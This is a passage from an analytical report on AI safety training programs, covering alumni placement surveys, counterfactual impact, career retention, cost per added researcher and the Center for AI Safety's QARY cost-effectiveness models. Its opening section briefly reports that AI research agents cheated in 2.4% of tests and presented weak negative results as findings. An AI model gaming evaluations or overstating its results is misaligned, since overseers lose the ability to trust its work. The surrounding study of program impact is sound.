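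The total costs also differ less than the hourly rates. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips that train the models, while eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200.

The study is still bad news for junior researchers whose main skill is improving a model's score on an existing test. The human participants had all worked in AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten problems, so they were more experienced than most new fellows. The study also casts some doubt on the idea that senior researchers' judgment will keep its value, because the agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own. That result covers only problems where people had already decided how to measure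 success.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using AI models and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

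The agents did all the programming without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested reasonable ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with an OpenAI model had almost all the same problems.

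Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also did not give any junior researchers the same question and six days to answer it, and many beginners would have written a paper that deserved rejection. The study shows that these agents fell short of a top conference's standard, but not that they are worse than a new fellow.

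Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so their results probably differ more because of the task than the model. The agents did well when a test showed within an hour or so whether an idea had worked, and badly when they had to decide what would count as good evidence. This fits the interviewees' view that carrying out experiments is becoming less valuable than judgment. Neither study compared seniors and juniors working with agents, so the interviewees' other claim, that AI helps senior people more, remains untested by them. AI could even reduce the need for supervision if juniors can ask an agent, instead of a mentor, why their code is failing.

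Chen did the work on automated researchers as an Anthropic fellow. The project involved choosing which failures to study, checking that the tests measured them properly and catching agents that cheated, which they did in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Fellows who can do this are at much less risk from automation than those who rely on a mentor for the question and the test.

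## What alumni surveys and career tracking show

A training program can count how many of its former fellows get jobs in AI safety. But a funder deciding whether to pay for another cohort needs to know how many of those fellows would not be doing this work without the program.

Suppose 80 of a program's 100 fellows work in the field two years later, but 60 of them would have done so without the program. Its placement rate is 80%, but it has added only 20 people to the field. An alumni survey can measure the placement rate fairly easily. Researchers can't observe how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, so they have to estimate it, either by asking alumni what they would have done or by comparing them with similar people who didn't attend.

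Even 20 may be too high. A fellow who gets a job ahead of another qualified applicant adds only the difference between their work and what the other applicant would have done. That difference could be small for a research job with dozens of qualified applicants, and large for one of the funded jobs that Teichman's interviewees couldn't fill.

Counting only new people also undervalues programs that speed up careers. In the comments on Holton and Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp, Kidd wrote that a large part of MATS's impact comes from researchers who might have entered the field anyway, but would have taken much longer to become competent. A program that gives 60 people an extra year of research each adds as much research time as one that brings in 10 people who stay for six years, but a funder who counts only new people would credit only the second.

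### What MATS alumni report

In 2024 MATS surveyed its alumni, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or an internship in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently, so 78% were working in alignment. Just over two-thirds had published research.

These percentages describe only the people who replied. Someone who left for a bank has less reason to fill in a form from MATS than someone who still works with its mentors. The distortion that results is called response bias. If R is the response rate, p is the share of respondents in the field and q is the share of non-respondents in the field, then

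share of all alumni in the field = R × p + (1 − R) × q

Of the alumni surveyed, 46% responded, and 78% of those were in the field. The share of non-respondents in the field is unknown, so the share of all surveyed alumni could be anywhere from 36% (if no non-respondents were in the field) to 90% (if all of them were). Neither extreme is likely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the overall share would be 57%.

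When MATS advertised its ninth program in 2025, it claimed that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in those areas that were still active. MATS didn't explain in the advertisement how it counted them. If 80% was also right for the people surveyed in 2024, about 82% of the non-respondents must have been in the field, a slightly higher share than among respondents, which is hard to believe. But the later figure covers more cohorts, and "safety or security" is a broader category than alignment, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

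The share of alumni counted as working in AI safety can depend heavily on what counts as safety work. MATS followed up with people from its spring 2024 extension about five months after the program and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. A program could accurately report either 61% or 83%, depending on whether it included the second group. A third of all those surveyed were doing independent research, which can mean living on a grant that runs out in a few months.

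MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The unsigned website that analysed MATS's selection process also reports these results and treats them as an upper bound on the program's impact, because engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply. MATS had trained more than 450 researchers by then. If it surveyed all of them, about 27% replied, so even if every respondent worked in the field, the share of all alumni who did could be anywhere from 27% to 100%.

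The survey is more useful for showing how long people take to publish. Among respondents from the fourth to seventh MATS programs, 77% had published something since MATS, compared with 36% from the eighth, most of whom had finished only recently. A survey taken soon after a program will miss much of the research that follows from it.

Respondents also said how MATS had helped them, naming research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The website's commentary says that connections and CVs dominated and that skill came up less often, but skill has the highest count in its own table. This matters because skill lets the field do more research, while a better CV mostly changes which applicant gets the job. References fall in between because employers trust them more than most other evidence and may choose better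 people as a result.

### Looking people up

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 fellows by hand and counted how many had taken a second fellowship. From the same profiles, he estimated that about 80% of alumni across nine fellowships now work in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits.

LinkedIn includes many people who would ignore a survey, but Clay could find only those who listed the fellowship on their profiles, and people who have left the field may not bother to list it. He used AI tools to extract their jobs, then used his own judgment, without a formal definition, to decide which ones counted as AI safety. He calls the result directional, and two readers were surprised that it was so high.

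Clay's estimate matches MATS's 80%, but MATS alumni make up a third of his sample, so the agreement is weak support for either figure. BlueDot's search for its 2022 participants started from a better list, because the list included everyone who had received an offer. Clay did not estimate how many fellows would have entered the field without a fellowship. He asked readers for ideas and said leaders of several fellowships badly wanted to know.

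### Arb's study of AI Safety Camp

Arb Research, a consultancy, tried to answer this question for AI Safety Camp, whose organisers paid it $10,000. Sam Holton did the investigation. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends there, and they and the organisers could comment on a draft. The assessment discloses these connections at the start, and an organiser stated the fee in the comments.

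The survey drew 24 replies from 249 participants. Four people said the camp was pivotal in getting them into alignment research (another passage says five). Eight more said it nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Holton put limited weight on these answers, because people with strong opinions are the most likely to reply.

Holton then looked up what 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps had published. These camps all took place online and were long enough ago for careers to have developed. Not counting camp projects and any follow-on work, 21 people had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it. He excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have been going into AI research anyway. That left eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

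| Estimate | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same four, if the camp converted nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |
| Tracked participants who first published after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Those among the 21 whose careers the camp plausibly changed | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |

Holton estimated from the last figure, with 70% confidence, that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp. He said he had expected to find almost nobody.

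His range is probably too narrow. With only 101 people, chance alone would give a 70% range of about 5 to 11%, even if he had judged every case correctly. He must have made some mistakes, and it is hard to tell whether they raised or lowered his estimate. Someone may have no publications because they are 22, and might have written a first paper a year later without the camp. But the method also misses anyone who went into policy, management or unpublished research at a company, and anyone with an AI background who switched to safety because of the camp.

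Holton estimated the cost per new researcher by assuming about 100 participants a year and using the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000. The lower budget with a 5% conversion rate gives $12,000, and the higher budget with a 10% rate gives $30,000. The other two combinations give $6,000 and $60,000.

Holton's typical example from the tracked group is Fabien Roger, who went on to work at Redwood Research. Holton's typical example from the survey is Leech, a co-founder of Arb. Arb was therefore assessing a program that one of its founders credits with his move into the field, though this doesn't make the estimate wrong.

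Some critics doubted that a commissioned assessment could be neutral. One argued that people rarely criticise a client harshly in public, even on a one-off job, because they expect to deal with that client again. Another objected to counting researchers, since a few people produce most of the valuable research. If one of the eight produces as much value as the other seven combined, the camp's value depends mainly on whether it changed that person's career. An organiser agreed that this was important and had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni for a second report.

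The Long-Term Future Fund evaluator who was unexcited by the camp's research leads thought they had become markedly worse since 2021, so would not judge new camps by the results of earlier ones. This is a good reason not to apply the 5 to 10% estimate to later camps, which are larger and rely on less experienced leads, but it doesn't undermine the estimate for the camps Holton studied. His study is still better evidence than MATS's surveys because he checked on people even if they hadn't replied and tried to subtract those who would have entered the field anyway.

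### Dividing the credit

One commenter on Arb's study had left a job, spent four months studying and working on a camp project while taking the AI Safety Fundamentals course, and then attended MATS. All three programs could count this person as a success. Such overlaps are fairly common. Clay found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA.

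If a student needs both the camp and MATS to become a researcher, each program can correctly claim to have added one researcher, but adding those claims together counts her twice. If either program would have been enough, neither added a researcher by itself, even though she would not have become one without at least one of them.

Kidd mentioned one way to handle this, the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It averages what a program adds over every order in which the programs could have appeared. With two programs, A and B,

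credit for A = ½ × v(A) + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

where v is the number of researchers that a program or pair of programs would produce. In both examples, each program gets credit for half a researcher, so the total is one. But the Shapley value is a poor guide to which program a funder should close. Closing the camp would lose a researcher in the first example and nobody in the second.

Kidd recommended judging each program by how well it does its own part of the pipeline, and spending the most on the stage that most restricts the flow of people. An organiser of the camp rejected this because people don't move through the field in order, and cited a research lead who returned the next year as a participant on someone else's project. Kidd's approach is more practical for a funder comparing several programs, but it would undervalue the camp if many of its participants are professionals who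 want to try research and never intend to apply to MATS.

### Alumni at AI companies

Whether a placement counts as a success also depends on the employer. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Hazell (2025) argued that fellowships give funders excellent value. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, asked what the fellowships were developing people for. She approved of Horizon, which places fellows in government, but thought that recruiting for Anthropic was bad and that the return on the money might therefore be negative.

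Another reader, Michael Dickens, called this a legitimate concern and replied that 80% of MATS alumni were working on AI safety, 10% on capabilities and 27% at AI companies. He thought 10% was too high, but that a ratio of eight people in safety to one in capabilities still seemed good. People doing safety work at AI companies made him nervous, though he guessed that they did more good than harm.

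Dickens didn't name a source, but the first two figures evidently come from MATS. The 80% matches the figure in MATS's advertisement, and a MATS staff member has written elsewhere that, in the program's long-term career data, alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs 8 to 1. The 27% overlaps with the other two groups, so the three figures add up to more than 100%. It may also include people at firms such as Goodfire, a very different employer from OpenAI.

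Clay roughly estimates that 4.5% of people from all nine fellowships, or about 30, work at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. This is consistent with the 10% figure because some of those 30 may do policy or legal work, and people can also work on capabilities at smaller companies.

In MATS's 2024 survey, only one of 72 respondents reported working on capabilities. If the true share was already 10%, a random sample of 72 would include at most one such person only about one time in 200. Some alumni may have moved into capabilities after the survey, or MATS may have changed its definition of capabilities work. But people who had gone into capabilities work may well have mostly ignored a survey from a safety program.

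The ratio of 8 to 1 also includes people whose careers MATS did not change. If 60 of every 80 alumni in safety and 6 of every 10 in capabilities would have worked there anyway, the program added 20 people to safety and 4 to capabilities, a ratio of 5 to 1. The true ratio could also be higher than 8 to 1, because MATS takes some people who would otherwise have gone to technology companies.

Some defenders of MATS think it would be acceptable for a much larger share of its alumni to work on capabilities, because far more people already work on capabilities than on safety. One imagined a field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS added 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1.

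The ratio alone doesn't show that this would be good, since what matters is how much safety research people do before AI becomes dangerous. But a simple calculation supports the argument. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away, and extra capabilities researchers shorten that time in proportion to their number. Another 500 would shorten the time to about nine and a half years. Safety research completed by then would still rise from 10,000 researcher-years to about 14,300.

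The calculation assumes that safety researchers don't speed up capabilities themselves, but some do. For example, training language models on human preferences grew partly out of safety research and made chatbots much more useful. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Kidd, also discusses the blurred line between safety and capabilities work. One critic of MATS worried that solving the alignment problems of current models could speed up capabilities without solving the harder problem of aligning systems much smarter than people.

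The case for working inside a company is that only its staff can directly change how it trains and releases its most capable models. Glass.ai's count suggests that the companies' safety teams are small enough for a few dozen good recruits to make a noticeable difference. If a company is going to build its next model anyway, it is probably better to have those recruits working there.

Elmore's objection is strongest if the company would otherwise have to slow down, perhaps because it couldn't recruit engineers or reassure regulators without a respectable safety team. That seems unlikely at the largest companies, which attract staff and investors mainly through what their models can do. But safety researchers who have no power to delay a release can still make a company look more careful than it is. A survey could help test the objection by asking alumni at these companies whether their work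 has ever changed a model's training or delayed its release.

Policy placements have a similar problem. Dickens was concerned that Horizon's fellows might not use their positions to reduce existential risk, though he didn't doubt their talent or that Horizon placed them well. He thought their public work was relevant to this concern. A commenter who had recommended donating to Horizon preferred to judge the program by where fellows ended up shortly afterwards and by a personal assessment of how good they were, but acknowledged having little evidence of quality to share. Most work by congressional staff is unsigned, so publications can't show whether staff use their positions to reduce existential risk, and a list of job titles can't show this either.

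### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

Programs could learn much more by comparing applicants just above their cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally good, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the program. MATS could do this with its waiting list. For each stream, it could take the last person to receive an offer and the first who didn't, then compare their careers two years later.

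Some people on a waiting list get in when others decline, which makes the two groups more alike. The usual correction is

effect of attending = difference in outcomes / difference in attendance

If 90% of the people above the line attend and 20% of those below it eventually do, attendance differs by 70 percentage points. If the first group is also 14 points more likely to work in AI safety, then attending raises a person's chance of working in the field by an estimated 14 / 0.7 = 20 points.

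One MATS cohort, like a lottery for a single summer fellowship, might be too small to give a clear answer, but MATS could combine several cohorts.

The result would apply only to borderline applicants. The strongest applicants might gain less from the program, because they could succeed without it, or more, because they could make better use of a good mentor. Many of those who narrowly miss a place will go to another fellowship. The comparison would therefore measure what one more place at MATS adds when the other programs exist, which is what a funder of MATS needs to know. It would be little help in estimating what would happen if every fellowship closed.

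A lottery among nearly equal applicants, which Kidd's case for a randomised trial would allow, gives a fairer comparison because mentors' hunches can't affect who gets in. But a mentor with a slight preference between two candidates has to give it up. No AI safety program seems to have published results from a lottery or from a comparison of applicants just above and below its cut-off. The closest example is Nagda and colleagues' study of undergraduate research at Michigan.

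Small programs can reasonably cite sample size as a reason not to follow up rejected applicants, but MATS and BlueDot are too large for that. Programs could look these applicants up on LinkedIn, as Clay did with fellows, instead of relying on them to answer a survey. Ideally, the application form would ask for permission.

Funders have instead asked people already in the field what brought them there. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 82 people credited a university group, but that count isn't enough to work out the groups' success rate, which depends on how many students they reached. Eighty-two would be an excellent result if the groups had reached 800 students between them, but only about one student in a thousand if they had reached 80,000.

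### Who stays

A program can count someone as a successful placement even if they leave six months later. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a 2026 essay by a participant in the Generator Residency, argues that programs measure placements because they are easy to count, and so can miss people who burn out, have a bad manager or find that moving to a new city doesn't work for their partner. One of the writer's fellow residents had been fairly sure of making a major life change to work in AI safety, but burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career.

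The essay cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and people with these problems may have been more likely to respond, which would make the field look worse than it is. In alumni surveys, response bias usually makes programs look better.

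Programs need to track their alumni for years because alumni of different programs may leave the field at very different rates. Suppose one program places 90 of its 100 fellows but loses 30% of those remaining each year, while another places 60 of 100 and loses 5% a year. A five-month follow-up, like the one MATS ran, would show the first program ahead, as would a follow-up after one year, when it has 63 people in the field to the second's 57. But after two years the first program has 44 people left to the second's 54, and after five years it has 15 to the second's 46.

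Clay thinks his dataset could show how many fellows still work in AI safety one, two and three years later, and he offers to share it with people who explain what they want it for. Such a study should also record how people were employed. A commenter on the essay suspected that a culture of short-term work drives people out of AI safety, as it does in early academic careers. If so, people on short contracts and grants should leave sooner than similar people with permanent jobs.

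## What a new researcher costs

BlueDot Impact spent about £440 on each of the 342 people to whom it offered places in 2022, or about £150,000 in all. If the course changed 20 careers, which is the generous count, BlueDot paid about £7,500 for each person it added to the field. The same calculation works for any program:

cost per added researcher = cost per participant / share of participants whose careers the program changed

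Several programs publish enough information to calculate the first number. Hardly any have a good estimate of the second, so most claims about what a researcher costs depend on a guess.

### Who pays

Philanthropists pay for most of this training, and Coefficient Giving probably pays for more of it than anyone else. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* names BlueDot, MATS and ML4Good among the programs it has supported. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation often made grants of a million dollars or more to a single program. It lists $2.34 million for ERA's fellowships in 2025, and it recommended $2.32 million for the research expenses of one winter's MATS fellows. ARENA got about $1.04 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*.

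The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, recommended about $29 million for AI projects in one recent year, not all of it for training. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs funds for them. It sends reports on its private funds only to donors, according to its *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of that money reaches newcomers.

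AI companies pay for their own fellowships. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies also set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, with over $10 million for safety research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the best-known sources of small grants, announced that they were closing it. The fund used to pay for many MATS extensions. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each on average. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's head explained that other funders now make similar grants and that the managers have other work they consider more valuable. Some of the grants he liked best, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, also created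 legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund.

About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. The rest, about $0.9 million, will go to the old fund's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* says it typically gives individuals, new organisations and new projects $10,000 to $150,000. The new fund's starting money would cover only about 21 grants of the old fund's average size, so it is trying to raise much more.

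The new fund may also be less interested in funding training. EA Funds argued in the launch announcement that the field already has many ways to find and develop people but too few organisations that can employ them. People can still apply for six months' living costs while they study, but their case may be weaker than before.

Donors have also lost some of the outside advice they relied on. Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that its evaluation of the old fund doesn't apply to the new one, and that Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund.

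Lightcone Commons expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Evaluators rank projects, and funders choose which evaluators to follow and share the cost of projects they both want. The funders include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. A newcomer may therefore have several places to apply, but with money from the same few people.

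### What programs spend on each person

| Program | Cost per participant | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 2018 | €579 | Ten days in Gran Canaria |
| BlueDot, 2022 | £440 | A part-time online course |
| AI Safety Camp, budgets proposed around 2024 | $600 to $3,000 | A part-time project, assuming 100 participants a year |
| TARA, 2025 | A$899 | Fourteen Saturdays, with volunteer organisers |
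| MATS, 2026 | $40,800 | One additional fellow |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | About $127,000 | Four months' US stipend and computing only |
| OpenAI, 2026-27 | Up to about $153,000 | Twenty-one weeks' stipend and computing only |

The company figures come from multiplying the advertised rates by the length of each fellowship. They leave out staff, offices and the supervisors' time.

Grant records allow rougher estimates for two other programs. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy recommended $380,800 for Chicago's 2025 summer fellowship. If the fellowship took 15 to 20 people, as it did the following year, the grant came to about $19,000 to $25,000 a person. ARENA's grant comes to about £31,000 a person if it paid for one round the size of the eighth, or about £10,000 if it paid for three such rounds.

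Kidd gave the MATS figure while raising money for 2026. It is the cost of adding one fellow to an existing program, so the average cost per fellow, which includes permanent staff, is probably higher. In summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, which would leave $13,800 for housing, meals, travel and other expenses. The winter 2027 stipend is $4,200 higher. If technical fellows also spend the full $16,000 a month that MATS allows for computing, and other costs stay the same, an additional fellow now costs about $81,000. Neither figure is likely to include the extension that most fellows go on to.

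At $40,800 per fellow, MATS would pay about $82,000 per added researcher if it changed half its fellows' careers and $204,000 if it changed a fifth of them. These figures leave out the value of speeding up the other fellows' careers.

### The Center for AI Safety's models

The most detailed attempt to compare programs is the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (July 2023), which covers four. The Atlas Fellowship gave high-school students a scholarship and a ten-day residential program. MLSS was the Center's own summer course on machine learning safety. The third is a hypothetical student group modelled on expensive, very active ones at top universities, and the fourth pays stipends to undergraduates who do safety research.

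The Center measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at the peak of their productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). The formula for one participant is

QARYs = S × A × ∫ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × s(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 60 years

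S is a weight for the kind of researcher the participant becomes. It is 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or doctoral student. Each weight is multiplied by the probability of that career, so a 1% chance of becoming a professor counts as much as a 10% chance of becoming a scientist. A is ability relative to the average machine-learning researcher. Inside the integral, h is time spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity, d is the discount for work done later, and s is the probability of still being in AI.

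The Center calculates this total for each participant with and without the program, adds up the differences, and divides by the program's cost in millions of dollars. Its simplest example has ten undergraduates, a budget of $200,000 and a 2% chance that each student becomes a scientist. A student who becomes a scientist starts work in two years and continues for 58 years on a topic with a relevance of 1, rather than the topic with a relevance of 0 they would have chosen without the program. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. All ten add 11.6, so the program produces 11.6 / 0.2 = 58 QARYs per $1 million.

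For the real programs, the Center started with these assumptions and replaced them a few at a time. The participant numbers below are calculated by dividing the first row of QARYs by 1.16, and are not published.

| | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Undergraduate stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $9,000,000 | $330,000 | $350,000 | $50,000 |
| Participants (implied) | About 110 | About 55 | About 155 | About 24 |
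| QARYs under the simple assumptions | 130 | 64 | 180 | 28 |
| After adding career chances and types of researcher | 350 | 90 | 170 | 130 |
| After adding ability and relevance | 3,100 | 340 | 980 | 900 |
| After adding productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 43 | 6.4 | 50 | 17 |
| QARYs per $1 million | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The stipends show how the steps work. The budget pays for about 24 students at roughly $2,100 each. Under the simple assumptions they produce 24 × 1.16 = 28 QARYs. More realistic career chances multiply this by 4.6, as if each student had a 9% chance of becoming a scientist because of the program, instead of 2%. Relevance multiplies it by another 6.9, since the students' average ability is about 1. The last step then divides the total by 53:

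28 × 4.6 × 6.9 / 53 ≈ 17 QARYs, and 17 / 0.05 = 340 per $1 million

The stipends rank first because they cost little and do reasonably well at every step. The student group also costs little per person, and it includes doctoral students, who will do research sooner. MLSS does badly because the Center thought it barely changed what participants would work on. MLSS is the Center's own course, so its poor rating makes the Center's comparison more believable. The Center rated Atlas participants slightly more able than the undergraduates in the other programs, but they would have to be extraordinary to make up for a cost of about $80,000 each.

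The Center also compared these programs with paying researchers directly. It estimated that spending $500,000 on one year of an excellent scientist's work would produce 84 QARYs, or 170 per $1 million. Readers asked how one person could do 84 years of work in a year. According to a reply, the Center had assumed a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and made small deductions for time and productivity.

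Another reader found every ability setting equal to 1 in the published code and asked where the value of ten came from, but seems to have had no public reply. If the ability should have been 1, direct funding would produce only about 17 QARYs per $1 million, slightly less than MLSS. The ten may be stored somewhere the reader didn't look. The order of the four student programs doesn't depend on it. But until someone explains it, it is hard to rely on the claim that student groups and stipends merely compete with funding a top scientist.

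### Two assumptions that matter most

The relevance of the research topics matters most. The Center calculates that switching between two plausible views about which topics are useful could change a program's result by a factor of 1,000. A funder who thinks the Center's favourite topics are useless should value training in them at close to zero, however cheap it is.

The second factor is the discount rate. The Center treats research done next year as worth 20% less than research done now. It reasons that new research topics often grow exponentially, so people who arrive early have much more influence over them. For a third-year undergraduate who finishes a PhD in eight years, the first year of work after that counts as 0.8⁸ = 0.17 of a year. All 52 remaining years add up to about three-quarters of one year. At a 30% discount, which the Center also considers plausible, they add up to about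 a sixth of a year.

Other people think the best safety research will need more advanced AI models than exist today. The Center for AI Safety's introduction to the models gives the example of someone who values research 20% more with each later year. That person would trade a year of research now for 0.23 years of research eight years from now, whereas the Center would want six years. The choice of discount rate matters less for ranking student programs, because most of them produce researchers at about the same time. The exception is the student group, which ranks first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

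The Center for AI Safety's companion model for professionals, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), is a good test of how far to trust the method. The Center estimates that a $5,200 social event at a large AI conference produced 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per $1 million. The event's total is three times that of a student group that costs $350,000. The Center counted people who stayed for more than five minutes, and the result comes from assuming that many established researchers each moved very slightly towards safety topics for years afterwards.

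Nobody could detect such a small shift in a researcher's career, let alone attribute it to a conference event, though these events may well be good value. The Center admits that asking practitioners to guess how a program changed people's topics is "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". It recommends comparing participants' research before and after the program with that of a control group.

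It also warns that its assumptions are "first-pass guesses" and that the organisers of Atlas were too busy to check the ones about their program. The models count only technical research, so a program that trained an excellent lobbyist or congressional adviser would score zero. They are useful for finding which assumptions people disagree about, and the low cost of student groups and stipends is a real advantage. But the final figures are too uncertain for a funder to prefer a program at 340 to one at 140.

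### From research years to researchers

In January 2024 a reader pointed out the Center's models in the comments on Arb's study of AI Safety Camp, and Holton worked out how the camp would compare. He took the upper of Arb's two middle estimates, $30,000 per new researcher, and assumed that each would do ten quality-adjusted years of work:

10 QARYs / $0.03 million = 333 QARYs per $1 million

This is close to the result for undergraduate stipends, which was 340. Holton thought it was similar to the Center's result for MLSS, but that was only 19.

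Joel Becker replied that 333 was much too high. At a 20% annual discount, even an endless career is worth only five years of present work, and the Center counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton accepted this and arrived at about 75 QARYs per $1 million. He counted ten consecutive years of work as about 4.5, assumed that half the camp's new researchers would become scientists, and ignored the rest. He added that a three-year delay before they started would halve the result.

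A useful career could also be much shorter than ten years if AI takes over the research or the most important decisions come soon.

| Assumptions | 10-year career | 3-year career |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts in full | 333 | 100 |
| 20% discount, half become scientists | 75 | 41 |
| The same, starting after three years | 38 | 21 |

Cutting the career from ten years to three removes 70% of the value in the first row but only about 45% in the others, because discounting already removes most of the value of the later years. The start date can matter more, because someone who needs three years to become productive contributes nothing if only three useful years remain from today.

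Even the corrected figures aren't fully comparable with the Center's, because Holton didn't rate the relevance of what the camp's alumni work on. If the Center rated their topics 10 for relevance, the 75 would become 750.

The calculation also leaves out the researcher's salary. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) estimates from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that supporting an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. Ten years would cost $800,000, so recruitment at $30,000 would be less than 4% of the total. A funder paying for both would get about 12 undiscounted research years per $1 million instead of 333, compared with 12.5 from supporting someone already in the field.

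Recruiting therefore looks like a bargain mainly when a university, company or government pays the salary afterwards. Holton and Yagudin likewise say that research paid for by someone else is effectively free to the original funder. Recruitment is also worthwhile if a funder has run out of good researchers to support, but a funder with more good proposals than money should probably pay for those first.

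These calculations all date from 2023 and early 2024, and nobody seems to have published an update. The Center's career probabilities predate the current competition for junior jobs. The low weight it gives engineers also needs to be reconsidered now that AI agents write much of the code.

### Hazell's case for paying

In August 2025, after two years as a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, Hazell argued for funding more of these programs. He wrote that the return had surprised him once he examined the figures, but he didn't publish them.

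Hazell argues that employers want people who can be useful immediately, while able newcomers lack training, contacts and knowledge of the field. He says a three-month fellowship can provide enough of these to change a career, and three months of someone's pay is cheap. He adds that investing in people is safer because nobody knows which research or policies will matter most, and that current fellows will train later ones. He credits his own start largely to such a program. He invited donors with at least $250,000 to contact him about specific opportunities, and recommended Horizon to people giving less.

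The argument about uncertainty is persuasive because a capable researcher can drop a topic that turns out to be useless, whereas grant money spent on that topic can't be recovered. But the argument holds only if researchers do change direction, and three months with one mentor can tie them to that mentor's subject. The prediction that fellows will train others depends on whether they find jobs in which they become senior, and Teichman's interviews suggest that too few employers have the capacity to supervise them.

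Hazell is right that a fellowship is cheap compared with a career, but a funder who will also have to pay for the career should count both. He says he has heard of at least four organisations whose fellowships drew exceptional numbers of applications. That shows that many people want places, but not how much difference a place makes. Holly Elmore objects to training people for AI companies, and if she is right, some placements do more harm than good, however little they cost.

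EA Funds thinks the field lacks organisations more than training, which is the opposite of Hazell's emphasis, but it funds new organisations and so has its own reason to hold that view. It also cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that new AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. If even a small part of that reached AI safety, dollars would become a poor measure of what training costs.

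In 2024, Kidd already considered training and mentorship a tighter limit than money. The average MATS fellow in winter 2023-24 got three hours a week with a mentor, or about 36 hours over 12 weeks. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues used for a human researcher, those hours cost only $5,400. But more money can't quickly produce another experienced researcher. If MATS changes the career of one fellow in five, it uses 180 hours of mentors' time for each researcher it adds. BlueDot's courses use almost no mentor time, because facilitators lead them.

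## Admitting many or concentrating on few

Every fellow a program admits takes up some of a mentor's time, so programs have to choose between spreading experienced researchers over many newcomers and keeping them for a few. They have to decide how many people to train, which backgrounds to take them from, and how senior they should be. These are separate decisions, although people often argue about them as if they were one. For example, one program could admit ten security engineers and economists a year from ten countries, while another admits a thousand computer science students from Californian universities. Someone who thinks the field is growing too fast may not object to the first program, and the second would do little for someone who wants more disciplines in the field.

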